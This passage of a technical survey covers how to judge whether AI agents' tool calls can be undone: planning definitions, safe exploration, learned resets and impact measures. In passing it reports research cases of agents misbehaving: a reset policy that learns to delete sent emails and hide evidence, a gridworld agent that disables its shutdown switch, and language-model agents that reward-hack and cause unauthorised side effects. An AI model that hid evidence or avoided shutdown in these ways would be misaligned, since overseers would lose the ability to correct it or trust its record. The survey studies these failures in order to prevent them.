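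Worst-case labels can also be too lenient. Switching off versioning, considered on its own, can always be undone, so its worst-case label would be "reversible" unless the person assigning it counted the loss of protection as an effect.

Tool makers can reduce the problem by offering separate tools for reading and deleting. *SEP-1862*, which became an official draft in February 2026, proposes that the harness send the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before the call and receive labels for that particular use, with the worst-case label as a fallback. The server could take account of its own settings, such as whether versioning is on, but not of the agent's other tools. Its labels could also be out of date by the time the call arrives, or deliberately false.

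Worst-case labels are reasonable for tools that agents seldom use. Approving every call to a tool that deletes databases takes almost no time if the agent uses it twice a month. Checking arguments and state is worth the effort mainly for tools that an agent calls hundreds of times a day, such as file editors and database query tools.

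## Reversibility in planning and reinforcement learning

A harness can check a bucket's settings before an overwrite to determine whether one known route to recovery is open. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, have studied the more general question of whether any route exists. Their methods start from a complete description of what each action does. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, study the same question when no such description is available.

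### Reverse plans

A planning model consists of variables and actions, and a state gives every variable a value. An action's precondition lists the values it needs before it can run, and its effect lists the values it changes. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy selects an action for each state. An action is reversible in a state if some plan leads from the resulting state back to the original one. This plan can have any number of steps, whereas Zhai and colleagues required a single inverse action.

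A small example has two variables, one for whether a file is present and one for whether a backup exists. It has three actions:

- "Back up" needs the file to be present and no backup to exist. It creates a backup.
- "Delete" needs the file to be present. It removes the file.
- "Restore" needs a backup to exist and the file to be absent. It brings the file back.

If a backup exists, "delete" changes the state from (present, backup) to (absent, backup), and "restore" changes it back to (present, backup). If there is no backup, "delete" leads to (absent, no backup), where none of the three actions can run, so no plan can reach any other state.

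An action is universally reversible if its effects can be undone from every state in which it can run, and irreversible only if they can't be undone from any of them. "Delete" is neither, because it can be undone only when a backup exists, so it is reversible relative to the set of states with a backup. A harness that requires "back up" before "delete" ensures that "delete" runs only in those states.

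An action is uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan works from every starting state. Setting a flag that may already be on, as in the earlier example, is universally but not uniformly reversible, because each starting state needs a different undo. With a precondition that the flag is off, "unset" always reverses the action. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give the general rule in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. If an effect changes a variable that the precondition does not specify, no single policy can guarantee a return from every starting state, because different starting states may lead to the same state.

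A tool maker who wants to publish one undo command for a tool needs uniform reversibility. A harness that saves the state before each call does not need it, because restoring the saved copy amounts to a different reverse plan for each earlier state.

### Uncertain outcomes and the cost of getting back

Many actions have more than one possible outcome. Canonaco and colleagues build on definitions of reversibility for such actions that Med, Chrpa, Morak and Faber published in 2024. An action is weakly reversible if, after every possible outcome, the reverse policy has some chance of returning to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if the policy is certain to return there eventually. The strong definition assumes fairness, which means that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often.

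Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent. Returning a delivered item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart can succeed, or it can fail because the item has become unavailable. The agent can reverse either outcome in one step, by removing the item or by searching again, so the worst-case cost is 1. To reverse an order that has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item instead of cancelling, for a total of 12.

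Those totals assume that adding the item works the first time. Because it may fail any number of times, the worst-case cost of reversing an order is unbounded, even though fairness guarantees that it eventually succeeds. The paper recommends human approval for actions without an acceptable worst-case bound, but this can be too strict. If adding an item fails with probability p, getting it back into the cart takes 2 / (1 − p) units on average. Reversing a shipped order then costs an average of about 12.2 units if p is 10 per cent and 30 if p is 90 per cent, but the worst-case cost is unbounded in both cases. The paper leaves out average costs because its models contain no probabilities, but a harness with a log of past calls could estimate them.

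The classification in this example also depends on the choice of variables. The model records only the status of the purchase, so a return that costs 10 units counts as exact restoration. Under the definitions used for tool calls, it would be compensation. The model also requires the agent to put the item back in the cart, which a user who regrets the order probably doesn't want.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks, looking for a single reverse policy that works from every state. Their results were:

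| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Certain return at a bounded cost | 383 |
| Certain return, but only through policies with unbounded worst-case cost | 506 |
| Possible return, with no guarantee established | 11 |
| Irreversible from every state | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

All but two of the 506 came from one benchmark domain, so their share is weak evidence about planning problems in general. The 813 unclassified actions are more informative, because they made up 43 per cent of the total even though the tests had a complete model of every action. A harness has an easier task in one respect, because it needs an answer only for the current state.

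The tests ran quickly because they searched only over the variables in an action's precondition. The general problem is much harder. For actions with uncertain outcomes, deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. The strong variants are EXPTIME-hard, which rules out such an algorithm. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend the definitions from single actions to action schemas, which are templates with open parameters, and find that some of the resulting problems are undecidable. A schema resembles a tool and an action resembles a tool call with its arguments filled in, which is another reason to classify calls instead of tools.

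### Exploring only where return is likely

In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) repeatedly acts, observes the resulting state and receives a reward, and so learns a policy that earns more reward. It has to try unfamiliar actions to find good ones. Most early theory assumed that the learner could always get from any state to any other, but a learner that crashes a helicopter cannot return to flying it.

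Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed limiting exploration to policies that preserve a way home. Let s₀ be the home state, and let S be the state of the learner when someone recalls it. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the return policy reaches s₀ from S) ≥ δ

The probability of return accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about its surroundings. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on this probability and require the bound to exceed δ. Any policy that meets this requirement is δ-safe, but the requirement also excludes some δ-safe policies.

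Their counterexamples to simpler definitions also apply beyond robots. In one, the learner is certain that one of two routes leads back but does not know which, so no return policy is reliable. A software agent may be in a similar position if it knows that a backup exists but not which of two copies to restore.

Another counterexample shows that averaging over uncertainty can mislead. Suppose an undo command either always works or never works, with equal probability. A model that averages the two cases gives each attempt an independent 50 per cent chance, so it predicts a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The true figure is 50 per cent however often the agent tries. Any harness that treats a failed undo as a temporary fault and retries it risks making the same error.

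In a third counterexample, the same action in the same state is part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of whole policies, not of individual actions. Switching off versioning is similar, because the danger depends on later actions, such as an overwrite.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and get stuck. The middle column shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

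| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution improved performance, but the strictest setting was not the most productive. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later used less computation to provide similar guarantees that a rover could return, also on an unknown map.

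### Learned resets and learned recovery

Robots that learn by practice usually need a person to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to do this. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions. The reset policy also screens actions:

1. The forward policy proposes action a in state s.
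2. A learned function, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability of success.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the learner skips the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person resets the environment.

In a small grid with squares that the learner could enter but not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The researchers also tested the method on five simulated physical tasks. In one, where an arm pushed a puck that could slide out of reach, the method earned the same final reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method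 needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned a higher reward, because the learner spent less time stuck at the bottom.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the learner cannot recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although having to replace a broken wine glass is worse than having to retrieve a block. They tested only in simulation, where a program can read the exact state and check whether a reset worked.

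A learner often does not need to return to its starting state. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a recovery policy that heads for nearby safe states instead. A function called a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, such as hitting a wall. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the learner replaces that action with one from the recovery policy. A recovery policy accepts a state other than the original, so it is closer to compensation or mitigation than to exact undo, which a reset policy resembles.

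The safety critic learns from violations that people stage before training, so the learner has to cause fewer of its own. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps for a task of lifting one block without toppling others, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method across six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a surgical research robot steering around obstacles. The robot result rests on three runs per method.

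In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a system could call a human supervisor at that point.

Discounting would be a drawback for tool calls because it gives less weight to distant violations. With a discount factor of 0.8, a violation certain to happen ten steps later scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Deleting a backup may do no harm for months, so a critic of this kind could score the deletion close to zero.

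### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) estimates reversibility from experience. It uses the idea that film of an irreversible event, such as a glass breaking, looks wrong in reverse, while film of a swinging pendulum looks much the same. The paper defines the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to state s after taking action a there. It is 1 for a reversible action and 0 for an irreversible one.

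Computing φ directly is difficult, so they train a neural network on an easier task. It receives two observations from the same run in random order and predicts which came first. If the learner moves back and forth between two states, each comes first about half the time. If one always precedes the other, the transition between them is probably irreversible. The estimate, written φ̄, is the probability that the earlier state also appears after the later one. For a learner following policy π, the researchers prove that

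φ̄ ≥ φ_π / 2

where φ_π is the probability of return under that policy. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the learner returns at most 10 per cent of the time.

The result is much weaker as a test of whether another policy could undo an action. If the learner takes every available action with probability at least ρ, an action that is reversible in K steps must have an estimate of at least ρᴷ / 2. With ρ = 0.1 and K = 5, this minimum is 0.000005. Only an estimate below it would prove that no five-step undo exists, and a neural network is unlikely to be that accurate.

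Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration reduces the reward for transitions that look hard to reverse. Reversibility-aware control rejects actions that look hard to reverse and draws another from the policy, so it is the closer of the two to a gate.

They tested exploration on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. The learner with the penalty consistently solved all the levels and did visibly better than the same learner without it. They tested control on a pole-balancing task, where choosing actions at random and rejecting those that looked irreversible kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps at the best thresholds. Two standard learning methods reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The estimator was trained only on random attempts that lasted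 about 20 steps.

In a third test, the learner could reach a goal by taking a stone path or by walking across grass, which spoiled the grass. With rejection, it learned more slowly but spoiled no grass during training. But the estimator had already learned from the runs of a random policy, and those runs must have spoiled some grass for it to learn from.

The researchers warn that a learner with fixed habits can mislead the estimator, and software agents have many such habits. Suppose agents edit a file in 10,000 runs and restore the old version in 50 of them, though they could have restored it every time. The estimate is 0.5 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.0025, which correctly reflects how often they restored the file. But this is far below the threshold of 0.2 used in the grass test, so the harness would reject the edit as irreversible.

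Later work changes parts of the design. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a learner that requests human intervention when a classifier estimates that its current state is irreversible. A gate for tool calls would have to make that estimate one step earlier, such as before the agent sends an email. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the order-based method for comparing only observations that are close together in time, which misses long routes back to an earlier state, and for applying one threshold everywhere. It instead uses a reversibility estimate that is updated during learning, and adds an explicit rollback operation.

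### The omitted observer

All these methods define a return in terms of the state, so they depend on which variables it includes, just as exact undo depends on the effect boundary. For a sent email, let m be 1 if the sender's folder holds the message and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the customer has read it. The sequence of events is:

| Event | With the customer: (m, c) | Without the customer: m |
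|---|---|---|
| Before sending | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Agent sends the email | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Customer reads it | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Agent deletes the stored copy | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the middle column, no action changes c back to 0, so the email is irreversible once the customer has read it. In the last column, deleting the copy restores the starting state, so the degree of reversibility is 1 and a planner would find a one-step reverse plan. A better search algorithm would not reveal the mistake, because it can only search over the variables in the model.

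A learned reset policy could make matters worse. It is rewarded for making the final state resemble the initial one, so it would learn to delete the sent message, which is also the sender's record of what the customer received. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that a robot has to judge a reset from its sensors, and joke that a reset it cannot distinguish from the starting state has succeeded in leaving no trace. That standard is reasonable for a robot arm and a puck, but for an email it would reward the policy for hiding evidence that the message was sent.

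Adding every possible variable to the state doesn't solve the problem either. If the state includes a log that only grows, no action that writes to it is reversible.

If the observer is included, Moldovan and Abbeel's definition works well even when nobody can see whether the message has been read. Suppose a company's mail server can recall internal messages until the recipient opens them, and half of all messages are still unopened after an hour. If recipients open messages at a constant rate, the chance that a recall still works after t minutes is 2^(−t/60). That chance stays above 98 per cent for about 105 seconds, so a harness could treat an internal email as recoverable at that level only for that long, provided that someone notices the mistake in time.

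### Applying these methods to tool calls

Most of the learning methods also depend on repeated trials. A harness can provide these for files and databases by running the agent on disposable copies, but it cannot copy customers or suppliers. The agent can practice on simulated customers, but whoever writes the simulation must first decide which messages do lasting harm, which is most of the classification problem.

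The incentives also differ. A rover in a crater can't earn any more reward, so ordinary training gives it a reason to avoid craters. An agent that emails confidential data to the wrong person can still finish its task and earn full reward. The leak harms someone else, so training would need a separate penalty for it.

The planning definition and φ both require a return to the exact earlier state, which can mean undoing other people's work. In the SQLite tests, it meant deleting a colleague's row. A recovery target that accepts any state without the agent's mistake would avoid this, but someone would have to specify that target. Checking only for a return to the starting state also ignores other states that an action may make unreachable, which impact measures such as relative reachability address.

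Researchers have hardly applied these methods to language-model agents. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning without resets, shows that the original line of research is still active. Canonaco and colleagues mention tool-using agents as a motivation but test only planning benchmarks. Kang and colleagues cite the learned reset policy, the order-based estimate and Recovery RL as foundations, but their own system relies on hand-written relations between tools. It therefore doesn't need thousands of trial deletions, and a reviewer can check whether the person who wrote the relations took the customer into account.

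## Impact measures: how much an action puts out of reach

A yes-or-no test of whether a learner can return to its starting state treats all irreversible actions the same, so breaking a cup counts as much as destroying a city. This is a particular problem when the task itself requires an irreversible action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. Once the learner has broken the eggs, it can't return to the start whatever it does next, so a reward for being able to return gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

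An impact measure gives a number instead, and the learner loses reward in proportion to it. At each step the learner receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the new state s deviates from that baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty for that deviation. The designer must choose d, s′ and β.

### Three measures on one small graph

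Suppose an agent has to free disk space in a folder that holds a report and a log. The folder has four possible states:

- **Full:** the report and the log are both in the folder.
- **Trashed:** the report is in the folder and the log is in the trash.
- **No log:** the report is in the folder and the log is gone for good.
- **Empty:** both are gone for good.

From Full, the agent can trash the log, delete it permanently or wipe everything, each in one step. From Trashed, it can restore the log, empty the trash or wipe everything. From No log, it can only wipe everything, and from Empty it can do nothing. The baseline is Full, because the folder stays as it is if the agent waits.

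The formulas below follow Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. If the shortest route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor, here 0.9. If there is no route, R is 0. The simplest measure is the unreachability of the baseline:

d_UR = 1 − R(s; s′)

Relative reachability looks at every state x in the set S of all states, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

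d_RR = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Attainable utility considers a set of goals G instead of states. V_g(s) is the most reward that the learner could earn from state s if g were its goal, and the measure averages the change:

d_AU = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

The folder example uses three goals: the report exists, the log is in the folder, and the folder and trash are empty. Each goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first achieves it, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

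| State after the call | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trashed | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| No log | 1 | 0.475 | 0.333 |
| Empty | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, Full, Trashed and No log had reachabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 from the baseline and now have 0, so relative reachability is 2.8 / 4 = 0.70. Under attainable utility, the first two goals each lose 1 and the third gains 0.1 because the agent has already reached it, so the average absolute change is 2.1 / 3 = 0.70.

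The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose it makes one call, and deleting the log earns 1 while wiping the folder earns 1.2 because it frees more space. Trashing the log frees no space. Under unreachability, the agent wipes the folder if β is below 1.2 and does nothing if β is above 1.2. No value of β makes it delete only the log. Under relative reachability, it deletes only the log when β is between 0.89 and 2.11, and under attainable utility, it does so when β is between 0.55 and 3.

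Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the third measure as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. They reasoned that designers often specify the wrong goal and correct it later, so the learner should preserve its ability to pursue whatever the right goal turns out to be. An action that interferes with many other goals probably interferes with the right one too. Their version compares the value of taking action a with the value of doing nothing (∅) and divides by the total value of doing nothing:

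R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ is the value of an action for auxiliary goal i, and λ corresponds to β. The division makes λ easier to interpret. If finishing the task ends the run, every auxiliary value falls to zero and the fraction equals 1. Finishing a task worth 1 therefore gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and a learner with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Three baselines

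Nothing in the folder changes unless the agent acts. In most environments other things change too, and the choice of baseline then matters as much as the choice of measure. Researchers have mainly used three:

- The **starting state** is the state when the learner began.
- The **inaction** baseline is the state that would exist now if the learner had done nothing since the start.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the state that would exist now if the learner had done nothing at its last step only.

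The starting-state baseline penalises an agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so learners using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. A software agent with the same baseline would have a reason to block a colleague's deletion. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the learner had done nothing.

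The inaction baseline has a different flaw, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the learner earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the learner had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the learner receives a penalty at every later step. It can avoid these penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalising each change only once, when the learner makes it.

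However, a stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If a learner drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the learner had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the current state and one from the baseline, with the learner doing nothing further in either.

### Offsetting and compensation

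Offsetting and compensation both add a second action that brings the world back towards the baseline, and an agent may use the same tool for both. The difference is that compensation repairs a mistake, while offsetting undoes what the task was meant to achieve.

Consider two jobs. In the first, a user asks an agent to renew a subscription that would otherwise lapse immediately, and the renewal earns a reward of 1. In the second, the agent books the wrong hotel, which earns nothing and can be cancelled free of charge. Each job lasts ten steps, and the agent loses 0.05 at every step where the state differs from the baseline. It can leave the renewal or booking in place, or cancel it one step later. The totals are:

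| Baseline | Renewal kept | Renewal cancelled | Wrong booking kept | Wrong booking cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1.00 | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Inaction | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The inaction baseline favours cancelling in both jobs, which encourages the repair but defeats the purpose of the renewal. The stepwise baseline favours keeping both, which protects the renewal but discourages the agent from correcting its mistake. The starting-state baseline correctly favours cancelling the mistake and keeping the renewal, but only because the renewal preserves something that already existed. If the user had asked for a new hotel booking, this baseline would favour cancelling the correct booking by 0.95 to 0.50.

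An undiscounted measure, which counts only states that have become impossible to reach, avoids the problem for a while. A booking that the agent can still cancel incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. Undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test with the inaction baseline for this reason. But as the cancellation deadline approaches, the booking is about to become irreversible, and the agent again has a reason to cancel it whether or not it was right.

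Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) argues in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that offsetting is desirable when the effect is not part of the task. For example, a learner must open the front door to go to the shop, but the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Closing the door offsets the learner's own action and is plainly right. Under the stepwise baseline with simulated futures, the learner is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

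To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs information about which effects the user wanted. Vika suggests putting this in the reward, by rewarding the agent at every step the task remains done instead of only once. If the subscription gave a reward of 0.1 for each step it stayed active, then under the inaction baseline keeping it would score 0.50 and cancelling it 0.05. The agent would still cancel the wrong hotel booking, because that booking gives no reward.

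*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the learner ignore harm that follows from the completed task. Many tasks have no single state that counts as done. And a learner that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper proposes using a causal graph instead, so that the learner may undo anything except the consequences of reaching the goal. It could then close the open door but could not undo the continued subscription. This requires someone to supply the graph, and the paper leaves tasks without a definite goal state as an open problem.

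Sagas have a simpler way to determine whether to undo an effect, since they run compensations only after the program has given up. An agent that booked the wrong hotel because it misread the request has no such signal. It would treat the booking as the purpose of the task and keep it, so the correction has to come from the user or a separate check.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first experiments used gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which a learner moves one square at a time. In the clearest test of whether a measure distinguishes larger effects from smaller ones, a box blocked the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the learner can still move it. Neither route lets the learner restore the exact starting state, because even when it can move the box back, it ends up on the wrong side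 of it. With the unreachability measure, the learner took the short route under every baseline, but with relative reachability or attainable utility it took the longer one.

Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five gridworlds they compared, while relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues first designed it, did so in three. In the other two, the agent using relative reachability put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt and disabled a switch that would have shut it down. The first failure comes from the inaction baseline. The second comes from penalising only decreases, because avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for changes in either direction. The comparison is therefore better evidence about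 these two design choices than about whether to measure reachable states or attainable goals.

The 2018 relative reachability paper notes that penalising increases in reachability can discourage a learner from making desirable changes. For example, an agent that asked for permission to restore deleted files would be penalised because it could then reach more states.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derived a similar measure from a simpler idea, which is to reward the learner for still being able to carry out a randomly chosen future task. A reward for being able to return to the start is the special case with only one future task. That special case prevented the side effect in a room with a vase, but it did no better than no extra reward in the box test and two Sokoban puzzles. The future-task reward, computed exactly, prevented every side effect in the vase and box tests and the smaller puzzle.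 The exact method ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, which had three boxes. A neural-network approximation left an average of 1.04 side effects there, compared with 3 without it.

Memory was the main obstacle to using these measures elsewhere, since relative reachability compares every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules and a learner may disturb them just by walking past. The game has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

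*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration without any information about what mattered. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects are disturbances to existing green patterns, which did not affect the task reward.

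| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks, but only modestly in the second. In the three tasks where little changed on its own, a crude penalty for every cell that differed from the start reduced side effects as much or more, but the learner earned less reward. In the fourth, the crude penalty usually left the learner wandering and earning nothing. The researchers tested each learner on the levels it had trained on, so the results in the table are weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar ones. When they raised the penalty weight far enough, the learner stopped moving.

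### Objections and replies

Many actions that users want are irreversible, including sending almost any email. Supporters of impact measures reply that the agent can still take these actions when the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. This works only if the penalty weight β is set correctly. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of useful values may be so narrow that a designer misses it. In the folder example with relative reachability, the agent does nothing at β = 3 and wipes the folder at β = 0.75, so a designer who goes straight from the first value to the second skips the whole useful range.

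Someone also has to choose which states or goals to count. If "the report exists" were the only goal for the folder, deleting the log would incur no penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. A reaction that produces a little toxic waste would receive a smaller penalty than one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of β corrects this.

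The same problem arises with messages. In the earlier two-variable model of an email, two of the four states are out of reach once the customer has read it. Undiscounted relative reachability is therefore 0.5, whether the email thanked the customer for an order or disclosed a colleague's diagnosis. Distinguishing the two emails requires weights that reflect what people care about, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback.

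One reply is that the choice of goals matters less than it seems. In the gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the box, and in SafeLife one goal was enough to reduce disturbances. Breaking things tends to interfere with almost any goal the learner might have. But the measure only counts the learner's own options. Alexander Turner points out in a comment on Vika's post that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the calculation. Disclosure has the same problem, because the colleague bears the loss and the agent can still do nearly everything it could before it emailed the diagnosis.

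Small losses can add up in ways that relative reachability hardly registers. Suppose a folder holds n files, and the agent can delete each one permanently. There are 2ⁿ possible states, and after k deletions the agent can reach only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. Undiscounted relative reachability is therefore

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The penalty is 0.5 for the first deletion and 0.999 for the first ten together, so an agent that has deleted ten files can delete the next thousand with almost no added penalty. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. Attainable utility handles this case better if there is one goal for keeping each file, because the penalty for deleting k of n files is then k/n and every deletion counts equally. The gridworld tests would not have revealed the difference, since they contained only a few objects.

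Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will crash if the learner driving it does nothing. Similarly, a website will fail if the agent that renews its security certificates stops. An impact measure with an inaction baseline does not penalize damage that the crash or the failure would also have caused. Designing a safe default for such jobs takes expert knowledge of each one.

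### Magnitude and remedy

The class of a call identifies its remedy, and an impact measure estimates how much stays lost if no remedy exists. The two are related because reachability and attainable utility both assume that the agent will take the best route available, so any undo or compensation it could carry out already lowers the estimate.

| Class | What relative reachability records | What it leaves out |
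|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Zero, or a small cost for the steps needed to undo the call | Harm done before the undo |
| Compensable | Some loss, because the exact earlier state is gone | Whether anyone has accepted the substitute |
| Partial mitigation | The loss that remains after the agent's best action | Who bears the loss |
| Irreversible | Anything from almost nothing to almost everything | Remedies that only someone else can carry out |

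A measure adds most in the last row. Deleting a scratch file and deleting the only copy of a customer database are both irreversible, so a gate that uses only the class must treat them alike. In the first row, both the class and the measure would miss the failed calls in the Optus outage if the state didn't include the callers.

The measure is also less useful after a mistake. A person can't tell from a score of 0.3 whether to cancel the booking, restore a backup or phone the customer, whereas a compensable action has a known next step.

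### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list the states of the world or compute the value of every goal for a language-model agent, so researchers have mostly measured something easier to check than lost options. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly examined such agents' side effects at evaluation time, after training.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of this kind, ran 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and counted an action as collateral damage if the user had not authorised it. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 38.8 per cent of runs where the request was ambiguous. Among models that completed similar numbers of tasks, the rate differed by a factor of up to 4.7. Because the criterion is authorisation, the count includes unauthorised calendar entries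 that take one click to remove and omits authorised deletions with no backup.

Two other papers build on the gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in the original box-pushing room, where they averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on a hidden score that also counts side effects. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapted the side-effects test to a database migration, in which the agent can alter the database's structure in stages or replace it outright, which is irreversible. Both show that the side-effects problem also occurs with language models, but neither adds an impact penalty.

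*RLVP* (2026) adds a penalty during training when the agent breaks a fixed rule, such as one requiring it to read something before changing it. The penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold without a measurable change in task success, though on a benchmark that the paper's small model rarely solved. A program can check such rules exactly, which makes the penalty hard to game, but someone must write a rule for each kind of harm, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary.

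*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the original idea and extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. It ranks five objectives in strict order: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping impact low, and doing the task. The strict order avoids trading impact against the task through β. But if avoiding any measurable impact takes priority over the task, an agent asked to send an email might do nothing, so the design depends on how the impact term treats effects that the user wants.

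The closest adaptation so far is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their system keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the values of auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models:

1. The main model proposes actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). A cautious default a₀ is always among them.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ(s, a).
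3. The penalty is Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.
4. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.
5. It observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the rate of loss that the operator will tolerate, and η is a step size.

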